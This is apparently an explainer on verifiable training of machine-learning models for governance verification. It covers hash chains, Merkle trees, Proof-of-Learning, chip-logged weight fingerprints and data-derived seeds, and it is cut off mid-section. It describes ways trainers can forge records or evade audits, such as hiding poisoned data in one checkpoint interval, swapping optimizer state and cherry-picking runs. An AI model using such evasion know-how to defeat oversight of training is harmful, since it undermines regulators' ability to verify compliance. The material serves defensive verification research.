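# Verifiable training: certifying computation with chained commitments and trusted roots

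## How a chain of commitments can certify a training run

Verifiable training methods let a developer show an outside party how it trained a machine-learning model. In methods that use chained commitments, the developer publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the model at intervals during training, and each fingerprint depends on the one before it. The first is based on values that the outside party already trusts. Anyone who accepts those values and can check each step from one fingerprint to the next has grounds to believe that the declared training produced the finished model.

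The trainer runs the training and must show that it did so as declared. The verifier checks the trainer's evidence. That evidence has to come from the run itself because a finished neural network retains little readable record of how it was trained. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. Berghoff (2020) pointed out in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* that nobody can in general work back from the final weights to what happened during training. Tests on the finished model are a poor substitute, since there are so many possible inputs that a tester will probably miss the few that would expose a planted fault. Repeating the whole run would settle the matter, but few verifiers could afford to do that for a large model.

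Governments have a practical reason to want such evidence, because current rules on large models rely on what developers report about themselves. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks and supply the supporting information. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warned that self-reporting does not replace external verification, and named cryptographic audit trails as one technique to begin with. International agreements would depend more on such checks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that the United States and China lead a group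 of states in capping the size of training runs, even though the parties do not trust each other. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), the political feasibility of such deals can depend on whether each side can tell that the other complies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for another approach, giving auditors comprehensive access to the major companies. For Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, the attraction of commitments is that a state or a firm could prove what it computed without revealing its secrets.

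### Training as one rule, applied many times

A training run begins from a set of starting weights, often random, and changes them in small steps. At each step, the program measures the model's error on a batch of training examples and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Every step follows the same rule, which Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write as a function f of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.

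The optimizer is the part of the program that turns a measured error into an adjustment. Many optimizers keep running averages of past adjustments, so two runs with identical weights and different averages will part ways at the next step. Random-number generators and the current position in the data matter for the same reason. The term "training state", S for short, covers everything on which the next step depends. With dₜ for the batch at step t, a run of n steps is then

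Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, dₜ), for t = 1, 2, …, n.

The starting state S₀, the rule f and the ordered batches completely determine the final state Sₙ, provided that the arithmetic gives the same result on every machine. The trainer can therefore make the specific claim that this final model results from this start, these data and this rule.

A run small enough to check by hand makes the rest easier to follow. The model has a single weight w, and each batch is a single number d. The rule moves the weight halfway towards the batch:

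wₜ = (wₜ₋₁ + dₜ) / 2.

Each step moves the weight w halfway to the batch d, which is gradient descent on half the squared distance between them with a learning rate of one half. The weight starts at 16 and the batches are 8, 4, 6 and 3, so the weight moves to 12, then 8, 7 and finally 5. The trainer claims that applying this rule to these four batches took the weight from 16 to 5.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

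A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require that the function be easy to compute and that it be computationally infeasible to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is one sentence or all the weights of a large model.

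A trainer can commit to a checkpoint, a copy of the training state at some step, by storing it and publishing its hash. When the trainer later reveals the checkpoint, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A different checkpoint would pass only if the trainer had found a collision. The contents stay private until the trainer reveals them, unless there are so few possibilities that an outsider can hash each one and look for a match. To prevent this, commitment schemes usually mix in a secret random value, which the trainer reveals along with the data.

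A digital signature links a message to its signer. The signer uses a secret key to tag the message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm whose tag it is. A trainer who signs a commitment therefore cannot disown it later, but the signature does not show whether the signed message is true.

### Four records in a chain

The toy run needs only a toy hash function. Take the previous record's hash times 37, add 11 times the batch and 7 times the weight, and keep the last three digits:

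hₜ = (37hₜ₋₁ + 11dₜ + 7wₜ) mod 1000.

The opening record has no predecessor and no batch, so its hash is 7 × 16 = 112. Record 1 gives 37 × 112 + 11 × 8 + 7 × 12 = 4316, which leaves 316. The fourth column below shows the remaining hashes, and the fifth shows the hashes if the trainer changes the second batch from 4 to 5 after the run.

| Record | Batch | Weight | Hash | Hash with batch 5 in record 2 |
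|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 16 | 112 | 112 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 316 | 316 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 792 | 803 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 419 | 826 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 571 | 630 |

This is a hash chain, a sequence of records in which each contains the hash of the one before. The edit changes the hash of record 2. Record 3 contains that hash, so its own hash changes too, as does every hash after it. A verifier who had saved only the original last hash, 571, would detect the edit because the edited history ends in a different hash. Reordering records also changes the last hash. If the trainer swaps records 2 and 3, it becomes 551.

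This hash function is too simple to stop a determined cheat. A batch of 11 and a weight of −3 in record 2 would also give a hash of 792, so every later hash would stay the same. Two different inputs with the same hash are called a collision, and a real chain is secure only if nobody can find one.

It also depends on the verifier having the 571 from before the edit. Otherwise, the trainer can recompute 803, 826 and 630 and present the new chain as the original. To prevent this, the trainer has to publish each hash, or sign it and send it to the verifier, while the run is under way. Haber and Stornetta recognised the same gap in their own design, where the only remaining fraud was to fabricate an entire chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Record 0 also has to match a trusted root, which the verifier accepts without proof from the chain. Here the root is the starting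 weight of 16, and if that value is bad, the chain offers no protection.

### Merkle trees

To check record 1 against the final hash, the verifier must recompute every hash in between, which is a lot of work when there are a million records. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the check. The trainer hashes the four records separately to get A, B, C and D, then hashes A with B to get AB, C with D to get CD, and AB with CD to get a single value, the Merkle root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the trainer gives the verifier record 3, D and AB, and keeps records 1, 2 and 4 private. The verifier hashes record 3 to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, then hashes AB with CD and checks that the result matches the root.

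Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) showed in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that with a tree of N items, the verifier needs only about log₂ N extra hashes, or twenty for a million items. They still preferred a plain chain where the exact order of entries matters, as in a laboratory notebook. A training run is arguably such a case, but the two structures are easy to combine, with a chain linking the steps and a tree inside each record covering the weights or the data.

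### Unaltered records and correct steps

Now suppose the trainer cheats during the run instead of afterwards. At step 2 it secretly trains on the number 12 but writes 4 in the record. The weight stays at 12, since halfway from 12 to 12 is 12. The trainer runs the last two steps honestly, which takes the weight to 9 and then to 6. The hashes are 112, 316, 820, 469 and 428.

This chain is valid. Nobody has edited or reordered the records, and the verifier received every hash on time. Yet the final weight is 6, while the declared procedure gives 5. A hash chain establishes that the records are the ones the trainer originally committed to, in their original order, but not that the trainer computed any step correctly.

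To find the false step, someone has to check the computation, most simply by replaying it. The verifier takes the weight from record 1 and the batch from record 2, applies the rule, and gets (12 + 4) / 2 = 8, but the record contains 12. The trainer might instead supply a mathematical proof that the step was right, or a statement signed by protected hardware that ran it. Each method checks a link, which is one recorded transition from a committed training state to the next. The verifier can check a link in isolation because the commitments fix both of its ends before the trainer learns which link will be checked.

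### From right links to a right result

If the starting state and every link are correct, the final state is correct by mathematical induction. S₀ is correct because the verifier supplied it or trusts it. If Sₜ₋₁ is correct and link t applies the declared rule to the declared batch, then Sₜ is also correct. Repeating this step for each link shows that Sₙ is correct. A single incorrect link invalidates the conclusion, as in the run that ended at 6, where three of the four links were correct.

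The commitments must ensure that each link begins from the exact state in which the previous link ended. If they covered the weights but not the optimizer state, a trainer could change the optimizer state between two links, and each link would still replay perfectly. Liu and Sharma list this swap as one way to introduce an invalid update, and their records commit to both the weights and the optimizer state before and after every step. They prove by induction that an honest record always passes, with the verifier's own copy of the starting weights and optimizer state as the base case.

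Valiant's *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency* states the idea for any long computation. If one step of a machine leads from configuration c₀ to c₁, and another from c₁ to c₂, then two steps lead from c₀ to c₂. Valiant imagined a calculation that takes many generations of humanity. Each generation hands the next its current configuration and a proof that everything so far is correct, because its descendants might otherwise abandon the project. A full record of the past would serve as a proof, but it would grow without limit. Valiant instead merged two proofs into one short proof that, in effect, its maker has seen convincing proofs of both halves. This required a strong new cryptographic assumption, because convincing proofs of false statements exist in such systems, even though they are hard to find.

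### Completeness and soundness error

How far a verifier can rely on such a scheme depends on its completeness and soundness. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) defines completeness as every true statement having a convincing proof, and soundness as no false statement having one. For training, completeness means that a trainer that followed the declared procedure can get its evidence accepted. This can fail when two processors round their arithmetic differently, because a verifier that requires results to match bit for bit will reject an honest trainer.

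Soundness usually holds only up to a small probability of failure. The soundness error is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the cheating trainer tries. In the toy run, a verifier who replays one link at random misses a single false link three times out of four, so the soundness error is 3/4. Replaying two different links lowers it to 1/2, and replaying all four lowers it to zero. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, notes that such errors have an explicit bound and that repetition lowers them, so a scheme that is unlikely to catch a cheat in one check may still be useful.

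Liu and Sharma write I for the number of invalid steps in a record. Provided that the final model is one the record commits to, the two properties become

Pr[accept | I = 0] = 1 and Pr[accept | I ≥ k] ≤ ε(k).

The bound ε depends on k because a trainer that falsifies many steps generally runs a greater risk of detection than one that falsifies a single step. This matters to a verifier because a scheme may be very good at exposing a run that is false throughout but rather weak against one bad update.

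A certificate that relies on a hash chain also holds only while its hash function remains secure. Collisions always exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so some wrong checkpoint matches the trainer's published hash. Thaler reserves the word "argument" for systems in which false proofs exist but take exorbitant computing power to find, and every certificate that relies on a hash chain is an argument in this sense.

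### From time-stamps to training runs

Haber and Stornetta proposed linked chains long before they were used in machine learning, as a way to certify when a digital document was created or last changed. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make a late insertion hard to hide. The simplest digital equivalent is a service that keeps a dated copy of everything its clients send, but it could read every document and conspire with a client to misdate one. Clients can keep their documents secret by submitting only hashes. To prevent false dates, the service numbers its certificates and links them, so that each contains the client's hash, the time, and material from the previous certificate, including a hash of that certificate's own linking data. The service cannot back-date a document because it has already issued the certificates that followed the earlier date,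 and they contain no trace of the document. It also cannot post-date one, because the certificate would have to include information from requests that have not yet arrived.

A time-stamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but the document may be far older. Haber and Stornetta saw an exception when the link is part of the event itself, as when a telephone switch requires linking data from the previous call before it will process the next. A training run has no such requirement by default, so a trainer could complete several runs in private, pick the one it prefers, and release its hashes at a plausible pace. The chain would be in order and each link would replay, but the verifier would learn nothing about the other runs.

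In May 2020, Berghoff, at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applied these tools to neural networks to address poisoning, an attack that manipulates a model by adding specially made examples to its training data. In Berghoff's scheme, the trainer builds a hash tree over the design of the network, the update rule with its settings and random seeds, a hash of every training example, the order in which the run used the examples, and the starting weights. The trainer then signs the root. The verifier confirms the signature, rebuilds the root, checks the data against their hashes, and trains the network again from the start. These checks establish with certainty that the trainer followed the stated procedure, but they require a second training run and can't detect a poisoned example whose hash the trainer included in the tree. The verifier needs separate methods to find such examples.

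A variant that takes less computation to verify adds checkpoints to the tree. The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, the trainer reveals the two checkpoints and the data for each, and the verifier recomputes only those intervals. The trainer must not know in advance which intervals will be picked. The verifier is no longer certain to catch a cheating trainer. If the trainer falsifies 5 of 2,500 intervals and the verifier checks 50, the trainer escapes detection about 90 per cent of the time.

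Berghoff also described an attack that makes those odds more worrying. Each entry lists how many steps the run took between two checkpoints, and the verifier can confirm the number only by replaying that interval. An attacker could record a normal number of steps but run many more on a large amount of poisoned data, fitting the whole attack into one interval. The verifier might respond by preferentially replaying intervals in which the weights changed unusually far. The attacker could then falsify neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change over several intervals, but this would create more false intervals and somewhat raise the risk of discovery. Berghoff left the size of that risk to further work.

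Storage was a modest concern at the time. A network of about 134 million weights, then considered large, was estimated to need at most one gigabyte per checkpoint, or two with the optimizer's data. At the same rate, a model a thousand times larger would need up to two terabytes per checkpoint.

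## Proof-of-Learning: stored checkpoints and the origin of the starting weights

In the variant of Berghoff's scheme that needs less computation, the verifier replays only some of the intervals between checkpoints. Such a scheme needs a rule for comparing results that differ slightly between machines and a rule for where a run may begin. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues offered both in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) credits them as the first to formalise the idea for AI models, and much of the later work starts from their design or its failures.

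Proof-of-Learning was designed mainly for ownership disputes, in which someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, and for outsourced training, in which a model's owner wants to know whether hired workers return correct updates. It requires that, on average, checking a proof take no more computation than training the model, and that forging one take at least as much. Under the paper's definitions, someone who steals a model and then uses as much computation to produce a substitute history as the original training took is not making a dishonest proof. That is reasonable when the dispute is about who did the work, but less reassuring for a treaty, because a state that wants to hide something in a training run may be willing to do that much computation.

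### A record in four parts

The proof consists of four ordered sets, each indexed by the training step:

P = (W, I, H, A).

W contains the model's weights at various points in the run. I lists which training examples went into each batch, and H contains signatures (in practice, hashes) of those examples so that the trainer cannot substitute other data later. A holds auxiliary information, such as the network's design, the optimizer, the loss function and the learning rate.

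The trainer compiles this record during an ordinary training run. At the start of each epoch (one full pass through the training data), it randomly divides the data into S batches. At every step, it updates the weights and records the batch's indices, a hash of the batch's data and the current settings. It saves the weights only every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval, and leaves the other entries in W blank. After E epochs, the trainer encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, which prevents anyone else from copying the proof and claiming to have published it first. If the data are private, the trainer can withhold them until a verifier asks for particular batches.

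The design has no hash chain. Jia and colleagues considered hashing each set of weights together with the previous hash, but a replay rarely reproduces the weights exactly, and even a tiny difference gives an unrelated hash. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) criticises a later hash-based variant for the same reason. But the objection applies only if the verifier hashes its own recomputed weights. The trainer can instead commit to its stored checkpoints and later reveal the two at either end of an interval. The verifier can then replay the interval and measure how close its result is to the second checkpoint.

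### Replaying the largest updates

The verifier first checks the trainer's signature, decrypts the record and examines the starting weights. It then measures how far the weights moved between each stored checkpoint and the next, and selects the Q largest moves in each epoch. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the data against their hashes and runs k training steps. If Wₜ₊ₖ is the trainer's stored result and W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's, the interval passes when

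d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance, which the verifier chooses beforehand. The verifier rejects the proof if a single interval fails.

The verifier replays the largest updates because honest training usually moves in small steps, while a forger who joins two unrelated training histories leaves a large jump where they meet. Jia and colleagues tested this and found that the jump was about as large as the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying the largest update in each epoch would have caught it, while replaying the same number of steps at random would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

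The drawback is that the verifier replays only the intervals with the Q largest updates, so it will miss any false interval outside that set. The trainer can also work out which intervals will be replayed. Jia and colleagues therefore suggested also checking some randomly chosen updates.

### How far an honest replay drifts

To find a workable tolerance, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 training images, and each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. They replayed the training with the same starting weights, batches and settings, and measured the Euclidean distance between the resulting weights. They scaled the distances so that 1 is the distance between two models trained independently.

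| Replay | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time (largest error) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Whole run with deterministic software settings | 0.569 | 0.816 |

After a full replay, the honest trainer's model and the verifier's copy were almost as far apart as two unrelated models. The paper attributes this to small random differences from hardware and low-level software. If each step adds independent noise, the entropy of the training path grows in proportion to the number of steps. The tolerance has to be larger than the honest error but well below 1, so the verifier must replay short stretches. The deterministic settings slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, replaying one epoch at a time gave a smaller error than replaying the whole run with those settings.

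Tolerance also weakens the argument by induction that correct links produce a correct final model. If each link is correct only to within δ, the errors can add up, and the verifier knows only that each interval it replayed was close to what the declared procedure would give.

### Random starting weights

A trainer that starts from random weights must declare how it drew them, choosing from a public list of standard methods. The verifier then checks each layer with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which assesses whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a given distribution. The test compares the share of the layer's weights below each value x with the share expected under the declared distribution, and finds the largest gap between the two. If a gap that large would be very unlikely by chance in any layer, the verifier rejects the proof.

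The test can detect a few steps of ordinary training. At a significance level of 1 per cent, ResNet-20 failed after an average of seven steps and ResNet-50 after one. They then classified 10.5 and 1.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with the 10 and 1 per cent expected from guessing. A pass is therefore good evidence that the trainer did not start from a model that had already learned something through ordinary training. The test can also reject honest trainers. If a network has 20 independent layers, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one fails by accident at the 1 per cent level. The verifier can avoid this by using a stricter level for each layer.

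Passing the test does not show that the trainer drew the weights at random. The test checks only the distribution of a layer's values, so rearranging them does not change the result, and an enormous number of different sets of starting weights will pass. A trainer could also generate many random sets and keep the one it prefers. Preventing this requires a commitment to the random seed, which later designs add.

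### Starting from an earlier model

Many runs begin with the weights of an existing model instead. Without a further rule, someone could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. Jia and colleagues therefore require the trainer to supply a valid, previously published proof for the earlier model. If that model also had a predecessor, the predecessor must have a proof too, and so on back to a random start, forming what they call a chain of trust. The verifier must also check the earlier proof, or just look it up if they have already accepted it.

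This extends the record across several models, possibly from different developers. But a mistake in checking the first model carries over to every model built on it, because the verifier accepts that model's final weights as the trusted root of the next run. The rule also excludes any starting model whose developer never produced a proof, however well known the model is. It covers only models that start from another model's weights, so it cannot connect a model to an imitation trained on its outputs.

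Longer chains also make honest trainers more likely to be rejected, because the probabilities of acceptance multiply. If each proof has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a chain of five passes 77 per cent of the time and a chain of ten 60 per cent. Jia and colleagues acknowledged the problem but had no existing chains from which to estimate its size.

### What the checkpoints cost

The storage needed for the weights is

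(number of steps / k) × checkpoint size.

ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so a checkpoint takes up 1.08 megabytes at four bytes per weight. The table applies this figure to the 78,000-step run, assuming the verifier replays one interval per epoch.

| Checkpoint interval k | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% |
| 39 steps | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
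| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% |

Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage but increases the computation needed for verification. With one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers keep anyway, each epoch is a single interval, so replaying one interval per epoch means repeating the whole run. Jia and colleagues halved the storage by saving each weight in two bytes instead of four, with little added error. Even so, 200 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion weights would fill 40 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's running averages, which the paper's algorithm does not save. For Liu and Sharma, the main drawback of this approach is that producing evidence at every step is slow.

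The verifier also needs a large share of the training data. By the paper's formula, which assumes that every example is equally likely to be drawn, replaying one step per epoch over 200 epochs would expose about 40 per cent of the images. Replaying 39-step intervals instead would expose practically all of them.

### False proofs and a test without the training data

Later researchers produced false proofs with far less computation than honest training requires, because the check tolerated some error and selected steps predictably. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that designers had relied too much on intuition about what a forger might try. They set out to define what a forger can and cannot do, and then prove how forged records must differ from honest ones.

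The threat model gives the forger the finished model, the training data and full knowledge of the training procedure. The forger wants to use less computation than the honest trainer did. Two assumptions limit how. First, the forger cannot reach the model with less computation than honest training takes, except by using the finished model. Second, finding data that produce a chosen update takes at least as much computation as computing that update, unless the forger's procedure gives the same update whatever the data. Under these assumptions, the forger can save computation only by falsifying the training procedure or the data.

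For a falsified procedure, Chang and colleagues prove that

I(D; T) > I(D′; T′),

where D is the honest trainer's data, T is its sequence of checkpoints, and D′ and T′ are the forger's. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Honest checkpoints reveal more about the data because the data shaped every update, whereas a forger already knows where its sequence has to end. If the forger falsified the data instead, any data that fit its checkpoints will look unlike the real thing. Both cases lead to the same criterion, which is that a verifier should be able to recover more realistic training data from an honest record than from a forged one.

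The resulting scheme has three stages, none of which requires the trainer to hand over its data. The verifier first checks the record's structure and starting weights, using the same two rules as Jia and colleagues. It then creates a small set of synthetic images. It trains from a stored checkpoint on these images, compares the result with a later checkpoint, and adjusts the images to bring the two closer. In the experiments, it repeats this 300 times. The technique comes from dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples. Finally, the verifier trains three new models on the synthetic images and tests them on real ones. Among competing records, it accepts the one whose images give the highest average accuracy.

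Chang and colleagues tested this against seven forged records for each combination of network and dataset. The table gives the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the best forgery, so the verifier picks the wrong party whenever the ratio is below 1.

| Dataset and network | 10 synthetic images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
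| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| CIFAR-100, three-layer network | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With the largest image set, the honest record won in all six cases, though by only 7 per cent in the closest. (For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the paper reports both 1.30 and 1.16.) Small sets often favoured a forger. The margin generally grew with larger networks and harder data. However, Chang and colleagues did not test language models, for which distillation methods are less developed and the computation would be much heavier. They also say that their implementation still needs a strict security proof.

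A more basic limit is that the scheme chooses between rival claimants, while an inspector who visits a single developer has no second record to compare. Realistic synthetic data also does not show that the developer used a declared dataset or left out a forbidden one.

### Repairing the replay

Other researchers kept the replay and changed the parts that had failed. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) made the choice of steps unpredictable. The trainer uses a Merkle root to commit to each epoch's checkpoints, including the optimizer state. Only after this commitment does the verifier learn which segments to replay, which are chosen at random. The trainer can delete the rest. For a network with about 300,000 weights, this would cut peak storage from 2.3 gigabytes to 140 megabytes.

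The saving conflicts with the secrecy of the draw, because if the number of checks is fixed and the draws are revealed epoch by epoch, the trainer knows when the last check has passed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently for each segment whether to check it, but their experiments included neither this nor the public ledger for the commitments. Their protocol also does not yet require each segment to start where the previous one ended, although comparing the committed hashes would be enough to check this.

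The tolerance δ also remained a problem. Nguyen and colleagues set it by replaying the verifier's own honest run, and expressed it as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during a segment. For their image classifier, δ ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One segment passed even though the trainer had skipped the last 15 of its 50 steps.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the raw adjustments that the optimizer turns into weight changes, because later operations can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also compares the whole distribution of differences, since a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights. After calibration on ten graphics processors, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest replays under fixed training settings. None of the attacks tested succeeded against it, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, while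 some defeated Proof-of-Learning with a checkpoint at every step. The wider spacing reduced storage and transmission by a factor of 1,996 for the language model Qwen3. These results cover only deviations that appear in the gradients, and the paper excludes attacks on the optimizer state.

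## Committed seeds and data order: proof of training data

Proof-of-Learning and its repaired versions rely on a record that the trainer supplies. A trainer can hide a run by supplying a valid record of a different one, and replaying that record will not reveal the omission. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed evidence that does not depend on the trainer's honesty. Chips would log fingerprints of the weights they hold, and the trainer would have to account for each fingerprint.

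### Fingerprints logged by the chips

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the trainer splits the weights into shards and puts one on each chip. Under Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware (its low-level software) interrupts training at random moments, copies the shard to the trainer's storage and hashes it. The firmware then keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a trainer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

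The verifier learns almost nothing from the hash of a single shard. The trainer must explain the hash with a training transcript, a record similar to the one in Proof-of-Learning. The verifier tests whether the transcript is genuine and whether the training it describes would produce the logged shard. If both are true, the verifier can check the transcript against the rules in force, such as a cap on computation or a ban on certain data.

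An undeclared run therefore leaves hashes that match no declared run. A chain that the trainer volunteers does not reveal a second run, because leaving that run out creates no gap in the first run's records. Shavit suggested that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large runs anyway, to show that it can be done, but acknowledged that this would not prove they had trained no other models. The trainer also has to keep transcripts of its small runs, since the verifier cannot tell the size of a run from one shard.

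### How many chips to inspect

Someone with physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its firmware protections, but most such attacks leave physical damage. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips, checking each serial number against a registry of owners, reading the log and looking for signs of tampering.

Suppose that a trainer owns C chips and uses c of them for a forbidden run lasting T days. If each chip logs f hashes a day on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part and holds a hash from the run is

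q = (c / C)(1 − e^(−fT)).

An inspector who samples s chips finds at least one of these with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s. A run of about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, needs about 3,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips to finish in 30 days. If the trainer owns 100,000 chips and each logs a hash every ten days, q is about 3.6 per cent, and a little over 60 inspections a month give a 90 per cent chance of detection. The table shows Shavit's annual figures for the same logging rate and detection probability.

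| Operations in the run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

In Shavit's calculations, a trainer who uses fewer chips for longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. But the guarantee covers only runs at least twice the size of the threshold, because a hash from the first half of a run could belong to one that stopped before reaching the threshold.

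Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10^25 operations if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Ten million was more than five times the world's stock of such chips in 2022. The inspectors' workload grows with both the number of chips and their speed.

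The scheme requires a lot from manufacturers and governments. Manufacturers must build chips that cannot run unsigned firmware, and governments must track every chip from the factory to its owner, or a trainer could build up a secret stockpile. The replays would also have to run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, to keep the trainer's data confidential.

Some computation would still escape monitoring. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and small runs can use consumer hardware. Chips used for training also run other work, such as climate models, that firmware cannot easily distinguish from training, so some chips would need exemptions. For now, Shavit's guarantee would cover only the chips that the trainer lets the verifier monitor.

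### What a proof of training data must do

All this depends on a reliable way to check transcripts, which Shavit left as an open problem. This problem is harder than the one Proof-of-Learning addresses, because the trainer knows the true history and may accept the effort of forging another. Shavit suggested having the trainer log a hash of its settings and batches before training. The trainer cannot yet know which weights the firmware will record, so it cannot prepare a false transcript that leads to them.

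Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed this idea for the data. They define a proof of training data as a protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier that certain data produced a certain set of weights. Let D* be the ordered data that the trainer really used, M* the settings, J* the evidence and W* the final weights. The verifier's procedure V must satisfy

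Pr[V accepts (D*, M*, J*, W*)] ≥ 1 − δ₁

and, for any false claim (D, M, J) with D ≠ D* that a trainer could feasibly compute,

Pr[V rejects (D, M, J, W*)] ≥ 1 − δ₂,

with δ₁ and δ₂ both far below one half. These are completeness and soundness, with a small error allowed in each. The evidence J* is a series of checkpoints, which divide the run into segments.

Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests and show which known attacks each one detects, but they do not claim to meet this definition. They also accept that any check that takes much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples, so they aim to detect changes to a substantial share of the data.

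Their protocol starts only after the trainer discloses a model. They liken it to the inspections of declared nuclear launchers under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, and contrast it with the IAEA's monitoring of uranium enrichment. A verifier who wants to find undeclared runs would still need something like the chip logs.

### Deriving the seed from the data

Proof-of-Learning tests the starting weights statistically, but a forger can still choose convenient ones, perhaps close to the final weights. A forger can also craft or reorder training examples so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent both by not letting the trainer choose the starting weights or the data order.

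The trainer first lists its examples d₁, d₂, …, dₐ and hashes each one. It joins the hashes end to end, appends a 32-bit random number r of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

A public pseudorandom generator then expands the short seed s into a long stream of random-looking numbers, which set the starting weights W₀. A second generator turns s into a shuffled order for the examples. The trainer holds back the last few examples as a validation set and trains on the rest in that order. The verifier needs only the hashes of the examples and the number r to derive the same seed and check W₀ and the order against the transcript.

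If the trainer alters one bit of one example, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the order of the data. This defeats crafted examples because the trainer would have to know the weights at a given step to design an example for it, but those weights depend on a seed derived from data that includes the example. Choi and colleagues knew of no way to craft examples that would work whatever the weights.

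The trainer can still choose among about 4.3 billion values of r, which the design allows so that developers can repeat an experiment with different seeds. A trainer can therefore make several honest runs and declare the one it likes best. It should be far harder to find a seed that makes training on false data produce a particular finished model. Choi and colleagues argue this informally from the symmetry of neural networks. A layer with b hidden units has b! arrangements that behave identically, and rearranging the initial weights rearranges the final weights in the same way. If those final weights lie far apart, training from random starting weights is very unlikely to end near a chosen set. The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any start.

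The verifier can compare W₀ directly, but needs some other way to confirm that the trainer followed the order.

### Testing what the model has just learned

A model fits the examples it has just seen slightly better than similar examples it has not seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it with the loss L, the model's error on an example. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

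M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set at W) − L(d, W),

and the change over segment i, which ends at checkpoint Wᵢ, as

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

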